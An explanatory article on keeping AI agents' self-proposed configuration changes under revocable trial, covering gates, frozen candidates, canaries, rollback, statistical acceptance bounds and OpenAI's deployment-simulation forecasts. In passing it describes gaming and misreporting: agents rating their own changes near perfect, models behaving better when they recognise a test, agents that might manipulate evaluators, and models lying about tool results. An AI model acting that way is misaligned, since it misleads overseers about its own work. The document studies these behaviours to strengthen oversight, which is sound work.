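# Provisional acceptance of AI agents' changes to themselves: shadow runs, canaries and rollback

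## Why an approved change stays on trial

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, memory, tools and code that let it carry out a task over many steps. Engineers call the instructions and code around the model its harness. The agent's configuration includes all of these parts and its permissions, which is everything that determines its behaviour apart from the current input. Some agents propose changes to their own configuration while in service. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update some reusable part of it and so change how it behaves later.

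Under provisional acceptance, the operator can revoke approval of such changes. The operator introduces an approved change in stages, monitors it, and withdraws it if it crosses a limit set in advance.

### What an agent changes, and what a gate decides

Many of these changes are a few lines of text. Some are changes to a prompt. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) gave small language models their current instruction and four cases they had failed, and had them write four new versions of the instruction. Other changes are to memory. GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant, stores facts about a code repository, each with its source, and uses them in later sessions. A changed tool setting may be a single number, such as how many past orders a support agent's lookup tool returns. The agent's own source code can change too. The Darwin Gödel Machine,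 a research system, takes an agent from an archive, has a language model edit its code and runs the edited version on programming tasks. The share of tasks solved on part of a standard benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 research methods and 14 products by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), includes both Copilot and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

None of those products publicly documents changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) based on a user's repository. One reason is that approval is much easier to revoke for a text edit than for a weight update. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an edit to instructions or tool logic as a named difference between two versions, which people can review, log and undo by restoring the old version. A weight update is a continuous shift with no such separable parts.

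A gate is the check that decides whether a proposed change may take effect. In Zhou and colleagues' rule, the update is applied to the agent's present state if the gate approves it; otherwise that state stays unchanged. The decision depends on the validation results, where the update came from, who had authority over it, and how widely it may apply. The gate can be automatic tests, a user's approval, an organisation's policy or a combination of these. In *AgentDevel* (2026), the gate's decision on each new version is based on which test examples went from fail to pass and which went from pass to fail.

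The agent must not be able to alter the gate. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. Their agent writes candidate rules for itself but has no tool for editing the gate, the evaluator, the stored test cases or the record of past approvals. Zhou and colleagues cite some evidence for this precaution from experiments in which agents' scores for their own changes stayed near perfect while performance in a sealed deployment remained low or got worse.

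### From candidate to committed, and back

The frozen configuration that contains a proposed change is the candidate. The configuration in service when the gate judges it is the incumbent. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes four states of a change:

- Candidate: the proposed change sits frozen, so that the version under test is the version that will later run.
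- Audit-passed: the change has met the statistical requirements and every mandatory check, for instance on tool permissions, access to data or spending.
- Canary: the change runs with bounded traffic, permissions or workload.
- Committed: the change has met canary criteria fixed beforehand and becomes the persistent configuration.

A change that fails the audit never enters service, and if a change fails in the canary, the system returns to the incumbent. Lonkar tested the statistics of this scheme only in simulation, without a working agent, but the four states do not depend on those statistics.

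The trial is the whole period in which acceptance can still be withdrawn. Some of the terms for its steps are familiar from ordinary software releases. In a shadow run, the candidate works on copies of real requests, but only the incumbent's answers are used. A canary gives the candidate a small, bounded share of real work, with real effects. At full rollout, the candidate handles all the work but can still be withdrawn. A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that stops or reverts the candidate if it is met. Rollback restores an earlier configuration. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a similar recommendation by Ponduru, who would promote an agent through replay, sandboxing, canary deployment, independent review and wider release, with criteria for rollback.

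Lonkar's sequence ends at the "committed" state, and provisional acceptance lets a change leave that state. Zhou and colleagues write that admission "should remain provisional after deployment", so an active update may later be revised, quarantined or retired as new evidence arrives. *ANNEAL* (2026) contains a working rule of this kind. The system gives a patch a trust score when first committing it, and flags the patch for rollback if the score is below 0.3 over ten tasks.

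Keeping an approved change on trial requires the operator to preserve a loadable copy of the incumbent's configuration, continue checking the candidate's work after the canary ends, and decide in advance what would justify withdrawing the change. Even then, Lonkar points out, restoring a configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done in the world. Side effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own configuration, such as payments and sent messages, remain after the rollback.

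### A support agent proposes new refund instructions

In a hypothetical example, a company's support agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and can grant refunds. The agent proposes new refund instructions for itself, and the gate compares them with its current ones.

| Configuration | Conversations with a wrongly granted refund | Per day at 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1.0% | 200 |
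| Candidate, in the gate's tests | 0.8% | 160 |
| Candidate, in live use | 1.5% | 300 |

The candidate also discloses another customer's data in an average of one in 20,000 live conversations. The operator doesn't know the candidate's live rate of either wrong refunds or disclosures. Based on the gate's evidence, the operator would expect the change to prevent 40 wrong refunds a day, but at full rollout it would cause 100 more a day than before, along with about one disclosure a day.

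This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The gate was independent, compared the candidate with the incumbent, and selected the one with the better score. But a single approval is, in several ways, weak evidence of how a change will perform in live work.

### What a pass leaves unknown

The disclosures show a gate's most obvious weakness, which is that it tests few cases. Even if the gate ran 1,000 test conversations that resembled live ones in every respect, the chance that any of them would contain a disclosure would be about 5%.

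Some gates run far fewer. Tayebati and colleagues' gate replays at most five recorded sessions: up to three in which the agent failed and up to two "protected" ones in which it did well on some measure. A new rule passes if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and lowers no score by 0.05 or more on any replayed session. Across 16 runs on three families of benchmarks, this replay test rejected 383 rules. In 211 of those cases (55%), the rule had improved the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. The gate had at most two protected sessions in which to detect such damage, so it probably missed some. Nobody knows how many of the 1,244 accepted rules caused harm elsewhere. Some of them had faced only a weaker check, on three later sessions with no protected cases.

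Harm can also build up over a series of approvals. Tayebati and colleagues followed five combinations of model and benchmark over time. In one, the agent's advantage over an unmodified copy fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The system also re-tested the whole rule set, but only for drops of 0.05 in single stored cases, and this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Three of the five combinations showed the opposite trend, so decline is not inevitable, but the possibility is a reason to keep a reference configuration, a fixed earlier version against which an operator can measure slow decline. Comparing each change only with the version it replaces would miss such a decline.

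Adding test cases helps only to the extent that they resemble the agent's real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) lists unrepresentative cases and poor coverage among the reasons test results may correlate badly with behaviour in deployment. Its method takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. This brings the test closer to the work, but a recorded customer cannot respond to that reply. If some live customers find that a certain phrasing gets them a refund under the new instructions, they will use it again and tell others, and a test set assembled before the change does not include such customers. Lonkar adds that a benchmark can also miss the effects of production load and unexpected interactions with tools.

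Zhou and colleagues give another reason, which is that a test judges one piece of work, whereas a change to the agent affects many later decisions. A workaround that suits one version of a software library can pass every test on the project that prompted it and then do damage when the agent applies it as a general rule. A refund rule based on one week of late deliveries could go wrong in the same way.

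Selection then makes the winning score too flattering. An agent may propose many changes, and the gate keeps the one that scores best. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error that comes from the particular test cases, and the top-scoring candidate tends to be one whose error was favourable. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the candidates are equally good, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *e*, the best score overstates the truth by an average of 1.03*e* among four candidates and 1.77*e* among sixteen. If the support agent proposed sixteen rewrites that all granted wrong refunds in exactly 1.0% of conversations, and each was scored on its own 1,000 conversations, the best would show a rate of about 0.5%.

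Hu and Tang measured the effect by also scoring instructions on 600 held-out questions, which played no part in selection. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when 16 questions decided what to keep, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 did. Those runs began from a crude one-sentence instruction, which left plenty of room for real progress. A support agent in service presumably has competent instructions already, so a smaller experiment that started from a good instruction is more relevant. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains there were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The mechanism should carry over to an agent like the one here, but the exact figures may not, because the tasks were short questions without tool use and the largest model that proposed changes had 27 billion parameters.

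Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules for the gate, and none beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. On one task, a conventional significance test lost most of the available improvement because it rejected good changes along with lucky ones. Fresh evidence worked better. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that had never influenced selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Live requests that arrive after approval are also fresh in this sense, and the support agent receives 20,000 of them a day. This is perhaps the best statistical argument for keeping approval provisional, since the operator can wait for better evidence instead of treating the gate's tests as final.

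Evaluation awareness is a different problem. It is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. A support agent might notice that a customer's name looks like a placeholder, or that the payment tool responds faster than any real bank. It might then follow the refund policy more carefully than it does with real customers. The problem arises whenever a model behaves differently because a conversation looks like a test, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

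More test cases reduce errors from small samples and lucky draws, but not the error that arises when a candidate behaves differently under test. If the candidate keeps to the policy only when it recognises a test, the gate will measure 0.8% whether it runs a thousand test conversations or a million. The operator can discover the 1.5% only by watching the candidate on work it takes to be real, but an agent whose approval can always be revoked may have grounds to treat all its work as a test.

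## Freezing the change and deciding whether a trial may start

A trial of the support agent's new refund instructions is informative only if the operator knows exactly which configuration is running, what to compare it with and which result would end the trial. The operator must settle these before the first real request reaches the candidate.

### Freezing and hashing the candidate

The operator freezes the candidate by copying every part of its configuration into read-only storage and computing a hash of the copy, which is a short string calculated from its contents. Changing even one character of the configuration produces a different hash, so recomputing the hash later shows whether the configuration has changed since the gate check. Lonkar would log the hashes of both candidate and incumbent with the trial's start and end times, so that an investigator can match every incident to a configuration.

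A copy of the refund instructions alone would not be enough, because the same instructions can lead to different decisions with a different lookup tool or different policy documents. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a record should contain: the model and its provider, the sampling and routing settings, the versions of the harness and tools, the snapshots of data the agent draws on, and the version of the checks it has to pass. A company that rents its model can't hash the weights, so it can only record the identifier the provider gives and mark it as unverified if it can't be confirmed.

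Memory is the hardest part to freeze, since it can change without anyone proposing a change. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report by the developers of a personal health assistant called Kicker, describes a test in which they deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and checked that it was gone from the database. After 11 idle minutes an entry was back, because the system had extracted it again from the original conversation, which was still stored. An operator who freezes an agent's memory has to stop background processes from writing to it, or have the candidate read from a fixed snapshot.

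LinkedIn designed its customer support system so that almost everything that shapes the agent's behaviour is a versioned file. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that assembles prompts when a request arrives, reads its tool settings from configuration, and keeps no state between sessions except what a conversation in progress needs. A new prompt ships as a new file version, without a code release, and the system can return to the previous version if a guardrail fails. Each help article has a snapshot date. A refresh points the agent at the newest snapshot but keeps the old one, so the operator can later determine which articles the agent had access to.

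New prompts at LinkedIn come from an evolutionary search, which usually runs once a week. A language model writes the first prompts from the company's business rules. The system then scores them, keeps the best, and combines and alters those to make more. If a prompt breaks a business rule, the system drops it or scores it zero. The winning prompt goes into service after offline regression checks and a staged rollout. LinkedIn tries new methods first on new, low-traffic tasks.

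In a two-week experiment, LinkedIn randomly assigned users to its old hand-written agent or to this system. The share of product and technical questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, over roughly 43,000 and 46,000 conversations, and the share of cancellations completed without a handoff rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. These are the company's own figures, and the treatment combined evolved prompts, a new way of retrieving articles and the feedback loop, so they are weak evidence of whether any single weekly update was an improvement. The offline experiments were much smaller, with 30 to 300 cases. On the 30-case set for one routing task, two generations of search raised the best prompt's score from 20 correct cases (66.7%) to 22 (73.3%).

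### Comparisons and margins

The operator then names two earlier configurations to compare with the candidate. The incumbent shows whether the change is worth making, while the reference configuration, such as the version the company launched, guards against slow decline. Suppose the gate allows for noise by letting each new version resolve 0.5 percentage points fewer conversations than its predecessor. After twenty versions, the agent could be 10 points worse even though every change passed. If the gate applies the allowance to the comparison with the launch version instead, the permitted loss stays at 0.5 points however many changes it accepts.

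For each comparison, the operator writes down a metric, a margin and the kind of cases it covers. Lonkar distinguishes primary objectives from protected capabilities. At least one primary objective must improve by a meaningful amount, and no protected capability may fall by more than a set tolerance. Mandatory checks are pass or fail, and a good score elsewhere can't make up for a failure. For the refund instructions, the primary objective might be the share of conversations without a wrong refund, and a protected capability might be the share the agent resolves without a human. Disclosing another customer's data should fail a mandatory check and stop the trial, because something that happens once in 20,000 conversations barely changes an average.

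The gate in *Safe Personal RSI* has such a veto. A confirmed unauthorised disclosure blocks an update even after the system has repaired it. If no version passes, the current instructions stay in use. The developers tried two deliberately risky edits on three models, and the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts. On one model, adopting the edits without the gate raised the number of runs with a violation from 21 in 140 to 39 with one edit and 55 with the other. The gate used simple thresholds, and the paper claims no statistical guarantee for it.

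Margins and stop conditions must be set before anyone sees a result. Afterwards it is too easy to choose a margin the candidate happens to meet, or to decide after a disclosure that one is tolerable. Liu and colleagues fix the acceptance conditions even earlier, before anyone starts optimising candidates. When the requirements genuinely change, they issue a new version and report it separately, so that nobody mistakes easier requirements for an improvement in the agent.

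The margins must also allow for the agent's own inconsistency. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Liu and Han of seven models in three coding harnesses, in which rerunning an unchanged agent reversed the result on a median of 13% of a set of hard tasks. Swapping the harness reversed no more than that. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, start their search for improvements from the tasks that one configuration sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A gate that runs every test once will record many repairs and regressions that the change did not cause. Rerunning the incumbent alongside the candidate shows how many to expect.

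Tests that never finished should be recorded separately from passes and failures. In one of Liu and colleagues' audits, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. Counting those as passes would overstate the candidate's performance, and leaving them out of the total would hide how little the test had covered. Liu and colleagues therefore record pass, fail, unknown and not run as separate results, and they do not count a response from a mock tool as a pass for the real one.

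### Risk tiers, and what stays out of the agent's reach

The care a trial needs depends on what the change could do. Lonkar sorts changes into three tiers before evaluating them. A low-impact change alters some wording or a minor retrieval preference. A medium-impact change affects memory retrieval, the routing of tasks or a multi-step workflow. A high-impact change touches sensitive data, money, safety controls or the agent's permission to act on outside systems. The tier determines the size and length of the canary, who must approve it and who may roll it back.

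The refund instructions belong in the highest tier because they decide who receives money, even though they are only a few lines of text and look like a low-impact change. For agents that can alter records or trigger outside processes, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or human approval may be more appropriate than live execution. The tier, like the margins, has to be fixed in advance, or an operator who likes the scores could lower it to hurry a change through.

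The operator has to keep the gate, the evaluator and the records out of the agent's reach, and also protect the test cases, which an agent can spoil just by learning from them. Lonkar keeps three sets of cases. The agent may use the development set freely, a second set is for comparing alternative versions, and the audit set is only for testing the frozen candidate. If the agent learns from the gate which audit conversations the candidate failed and rewrites its instructions accordingly, the rewritten version needs a new audit set. A log should show which candidate was tested on which cases and whether any results reached the agent.

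Permissions also need to be enforced outside the agent, because even well-tested instructions can't close a gap in the runtime. Kicker's developers found that their runtime let the assistant send a simulated mail provider a request to save a draft, although the assistant had only read access. The provider refused the request, but the runtime should have refused it first.

The last rule is that the candidate may not change itself during the trial. The support agent can keep proposing changes, but each proposal must wait as a new candidate with its own hash. Otherwise, the operator would be collecting evidence about a configuration that no longer exists.

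### A gate that replays five sessions

The operator must then decide how much evidence is enough to start the trial. Tayebati and colleagues chose a light test, in which a gate replays its few stored failures and protected sessions with the agent's new rule in force. The process starts with an evaluator that scores the agent after every turn. An alarm goes off if a score has made no real progress over ten evaluations without ever reaching 0.5, or has dropped more than 0.15 below its best. If a more detailed check then confirms a specific failure, the system stores the session, and the agent reads the report and writes a rule, such as verifying the path before deleting a file.

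The protected sessions come from the same store of failures, so none of them went well throughout. Each is protected only on the measures where the agent did well. The support agent makes no refund error in 99% of its conversations, so such a store would leave out most of the behaviour worth protecting.

Even so, damage to protected behaviour accounted for 211 of the 383 rejections by replay. A gate that only checked whether the original problem had gone away would have accepted all of those rules. Some of the damage was large, including one drop of 0.60 in task completion, but other cases may have been noise. The replay gate makes up to 20 comparisons (five sessions on four measures) and rejects a rule if any of them shows a drop of 0.05. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of showing such a drop by chance alone, a gate making all 20 would reject a harmless rule 64% of the time.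 Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have given the same verdict.

When replay was impossible or inconclusive, the gate used a weaker check, a forward trial of three sessions without protected cases. It accepted a rule if the failure stopped or became at least 5 percentage points less frequent. When there was no earlier data, the gate set the earlier failure rate at 100%, so one clean session out of three was enough. A rule that did nothing would then pass 87.5% of the time if the failure occurred at random in half of all sessions. Replay accounted for 420 of the 1,244 accepted rules, so about two thirds got in through the weaker check. The gate rejected no rules in the four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible.

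The study compared the agent with and without the whole system in 16 pairs of runs, covering four models and four sets of tasks. The average task score was higher with the system in all 16, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In the larger of those two, on 166 tasks, the average rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues never ran a version that accepted every rule immediately, so they can't say how much of the gain is due to the gate. Liu and colleagues cite such a comparison for a different gate, GUARD. Over 236 test tasks, the original harness averaged 65.81% accuracy. Promoting only changes that passed the gate raised this to 66.46%, while promoting the best-scoring change unconditionally lowered it to 56.11%. On those figures, the gate was useful mainly for preventing losses.

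Tayebati and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline that accompanied one growing set of approved rules. The rules may have competed for the model's attention, or rules that were sound individually may have conflicted, and their data can't distinguish between the two. The text the model read each turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the unmodified agent. Replaying a stored session may not reproduce this crowding. A cap on the number of rules, or a regular comparison with the reference configuration, would probably help more than a stricter test of each rule.

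All of this assumes that the agent is not trying to get around the gate. Tayebati and colleagues do not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores behaviour through another channel, or writes a rule that causes harm none of the measures can detect. The evaluator also made mistakes without being manipulated. During development, the language models that scored the sessions marked the agent down for using the harness's own diagnostic tools, until the researchers corrected the scoring instructions. Before the correction, this error appeared in 14% of the explanations they sampled.

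### Correcting for a biased evaluator

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, is an attempt to put a limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad change, evaluator mistakes included. Both configurations handle the same cases and receive scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator's average difference between them, over *n* fresh cases, is an estimate of the improvement. To allow for luck, Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its true value. If the operator accepts a probability *e* of error, the deduction is

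√(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*).

A second deduction deals with the evaluator. On *m* further cases, a more trusted procedure also scores both configurations. It might consist of trained reviewers who don't know which configuration wrote which answer. The average amount by which the everyday evaluator favours the candidate, compared with the reviewers, is an estimate of its bias. The operator subtracts this estimate and a further allowance for luck,

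√(8 ln(1/*e*) / *m*).

This allowance is larger because the disagreement between two differences can range from −2 to 2. Lonkar repeats the calibration for every candidate because a change may affect the evaluator's scoring as well as the agent's work. If the new refund instructions made the agent quote the policy in every answer, an automatic judge might score quoting the policy as following it.

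Subtracting both deductions gives a cautious estimate of the true difference. The candidate passes if this estimate exceeds the required improvement over the incumbent on at least one primary objective, and if no protected capability could be worse than the reference by more than its tolerance. The second condition is a non-inferiority test, a method used in drug trials to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

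An agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a bad one through by luck. With a 5% risk each time, fifty bad candidates have a 92% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. Lonkar therefore divides a total error budget α among all the candidates there will ever be. For candidate number *j*, with *R* tests, the allowed error for each deduction is

*e* = 3α / (π²*j*²*R*).

The sum of 1/*j*² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so the evaluation errors add up to α/2 and the calibration errors to another α/2. However many changes the agent proposes, the chance of ever accepting one that fails the stated requirements is at most α. The count of proposed changes must never restart, even after a rollback. The guarantee also requires independent cases, so several conversations with the same customer can't each count as a full case.

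The reference configuration will eventually become outdated. Lonkar allows a replacement only after a separate test against the old reference, with its own tolerance. The total decline from the original is then at most the current tolerance plus the tolerances of all the replacements. With a current tolerance of 0.02 and three replacements at 0.01 each, the agent could be at most 0.05 worse than the first reference on that measure. This limit holds only if the measure and the kind of cases stay the same.

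Lonkar tested the method in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good (a true improvement of 0.25) or harmful (a loss of 0.10), and the required improvement was 0.05. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, a rule that ignored the bias accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns would be expected to contain no harmful candidates, so the rule failed in practically every campaign where it could. With a bias of 0.10, it accepted no harmful candidates, because they appeared to bring no improvement.

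The calibrated rule accepted no harmful candidate in any of these conditions, but it depended on calibration cases that reflected the evaluator's bias on the audit cases. In a further test with only harmful candidates, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 on the audit cases but 0.05 on the calibration cases, and the calibrated rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. All of these data are synthetic, and Lonkar, the framework's only author, chose the effects and biases.

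### What offline proof would cost

Lonkar also gives sample sizes that are sufficient for a good candidate to pass with high probability. If its true improvement exceeds the required one by a gap *g*, and the operator reserves half of that gap for each kind of uncertainty, the numbers are

*n* = 8 ln(1/*e*) / (0.25*g*²) and *m* = 32 ln(1/*e*) / (0.25*g*²).

For a total error of 5%, two tests and a gap of 0.1, this gives:

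| Candidate | Allowed error *e* | Audit cases per test | Calibration cases per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0076 | 15,600 | 62,500 |
| 10th | 0.000076 | 30,400 | 121,400 |
| 100th | 0.00000076 | 45,100 | 180,400 |

The calibration cases take the most work because they need the trusted procedure. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, testing the first candidate once would take about 5,200 hours. An agent that proposed one change a week would reach the tenth candidate in just over two months. With 300 cases, the size of Wang and colleagues' largest offline set at LinkedIn, the first deduction alone would be 0.18. With five replayed sessions, the same deduction would be 1.4, and no candidate could pass because the largest possible difference is 1.

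A gap of 0.1 is also generous, since the refund instructions appeared to reduce wrong refunds only from 1.0% to 0.8%, a gap of 0.002. The required samples grow with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap that small would require 2,500 times as many audit conversations. That is 39 million, or more than five years of the company's traffic.

Much of this requirement comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that scores vary as widely as possible. Wrong refunds are rare, so the scores vary much less. A conventional comparison of two proportions would need about 28,000 conversations per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive. Lonkar acknowledges that bounds that take the variance into account can be tighter. However, the 28,000 figure doesn't allow for a biased evaluator or a long series of candidates.

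Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when a change improves the average result over all the tasks users bring. They separate the tasks on which the current agent fails from those on which it succeeds. If a change adds *L* to the overall average through the failed tasks, and alters results on the others by at most δ on average, the overall gain is at least *L* − (1 − *Z*)δ, where *Z* is the current failure rate. For example, if *Z* = 0.2, *L* = 0.06 and δ = 0.05, the gain is at least 0.02. Their gate accepts a change only if this lower bound stays above zero after allowing for measurement error, and the guaranteed gains add up over successive accepted changes.

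This rule gets harder to satisfy as the agent improves. The support agent goes wrong on refunds in 1% of conversations, so no change can raise its score by more than 0.01. The gate could approve a change only if it altered results in the other 99% of conversations by less than about one percentage point on average, with all measurement error counted against the change. A second rule, which uses each candidate's measured losses instead of the worst permitted loss, can approve some changes that this one can't. But Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed still grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining distance from a perfect score.

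Such caution also excludes good changes. In an experiment on Python programming problems, only 2 of 288 generated changes passed validation on 48 tasks. On separate tasks, between 26% and 38.5% appeared to meet the same target, depending on how the system generated them. Those percentages are uncertain, and the target was loose enough that a change could meet it without producing an overall gain. Further runs confirmed that one rejected change was a real improvement. Its estimated contribution in validation had been 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence limit was 0.038.

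Unlike Lonkar's rule, this one permits losses on some tasks if the average still rises. The support agent's disclosures would lower an average by 0.00005, and slightly fewer wrong refunds would easily outweigh that. Lonkar's separate limits and mandatory checks are the better model for a company responsible for its customers' data, even if it can't collect samples as large as his.

Gathering more offline proof would also not have protected the company from this change, because the higher rate of wrong refunds appears only in live use. Calibration would not have helped either, since the reviewers would have judged the same test conversations.

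It makes more sense to use the gate to decide whether a limited trial is worth the risk, and the trial to find out whether the change is an improvement. Deciding whether to start a trial takes far less evidence than showing improvement. Eight wrong refunds in 1,000 test conversations would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1.4% in conversations of that kind. Together with the mandatory checks and a replay of past failures and successes, that test would catch a badly broken set of instructions. This is too little evidence to let the candidate issue refunds to all customers, but it is enough for a shadow run, where the candidate's decisions don't trigger any refunds.

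## Shadow runs on live traffic

How much a shadow run reveals depends on where the candidate's conversations come from. The operator can replay stored failures, regenerate answers to recorded conversations, or mirror live requests.

### Replay, regeneration and mirroring

In a replay of stored failures, such as the one in Tayebati and colleagues' gate, the cases are fixed, and the candidate affects only how they are handled. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system in a similar way, by rerunning a small set of internal tasks on which a model had misbehaved. Replay shows whether an old fault has returned. It can't show how common a fault is, since the operator kept those cases because they went wrong. It also misses any fault that the candidate introduces into conversations that used to go well.

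Regeneration starts from a random sample of recorded conversations. The operator cuts each one off after a customer's message and has the candidate write the next reply, including any tool calls needed to produce it. The earlier messages, including the incumbent's answers, stay as recorded. Because the sample is random, the share of faulty replies is an estimate of how often the fault would occur in service. The test doesn't show how customers would respond to the new reply, and it doesn't cover anything they have started asking about since the recording.

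Mirroring sends the candidate a copy of each request as it comes in. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests running a model this way alongside the existing workflow for high-risk uses in clinical software. The main advantage over a recording is that the requests are current. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as the final benchmark because no recorded trace fully matches it, and a version that worked yesterday may fail as the workload changes. If a courier goes on strike on Monday, the support agent will get refund requests on Tuesday unlike any in last month's logs.

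Mirroring still doesn't show how the customer would react to the candidate. Suppose the candidate asks for a photo of a damaged lamp, and the incumbent grants the refund at once. The customer's next message is "thanks", which makes no sense as a reply to the candidate. The operator can stop the comparison there, or discard the candidate's reply and continue from the incumbent's version of the conversation. The second option turns mirroring into a series of single-reply tests, much like regeneration.

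A simulated customer could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes test conversations about mental health and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to each answer, so the conversation can go differently with each model. A simulated refund customer would answer the request for a photo, but it is much less certain to find the same loopholes as 20,000 real customers a day.

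### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has used regeneration on a large scale to forecast how new models will behave, and has checked the forecasts against live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to each message, called the prefix, and remove everything after it.
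2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grading prompt for each kind. A language model applies the prompts, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
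5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Freezing the graders prevents a change in grading from being mistaken for a change in the model. The final step checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how accurate the forecasts were.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about what a tool had returned. It excluded business accounts, coding work and conversations with attached files. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results, but analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

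### How accurate the forecasts were

One of the baselines was in effect a replay of stored failures, using real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the stored prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where the stored prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so couldn't indicate a direction. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate changed little, simulation was correct in 20 and the stored prompts in 16.

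The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Any forecast that put the common faults high and the rare ones low would correlate well with them, including one that assumed every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of fault, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. This suggests that simulation is useful for spotting changes, although nobody knows before release which rates will change.

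Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, close to the 198 that the simulation had predicted. The simulation did much worse on "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. It predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a far smaller median error, a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

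To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations. Since the model and the kind of conversation were the same, any gap between the simulated and live rates had to come from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the problem arose because they sampled replies with different software than the live product uses, and they have since corrected this.

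The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before seeing the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. Once these were corrected, the simulation's rate forecasts still beat those from the stored prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation.

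There is less evidence that the audit can find new faults. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### From new models to an agent's own changes

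OpenAI's forecasts concern new models, whereas the support agent keeps its model and changes its instructions. The procedure is still easy to apply, because it requires only a candidate that can answer, a sample of real requests and graders that stay the same, but the accuracy figures may not apply to instruction changes.

A few new lines of instructions will often change behaviour less than a new model does, and the simulation's error can easily hide a small change. The candidate's wrong refunds rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, a factor of 1.5, which is no larger than OpenAI's median error. The company would therefore learn little from comparing the candidate's simulated rate with the incumbent's live rate. It is better to run both configurations through the same simulation, because many of the distortions will affect both.

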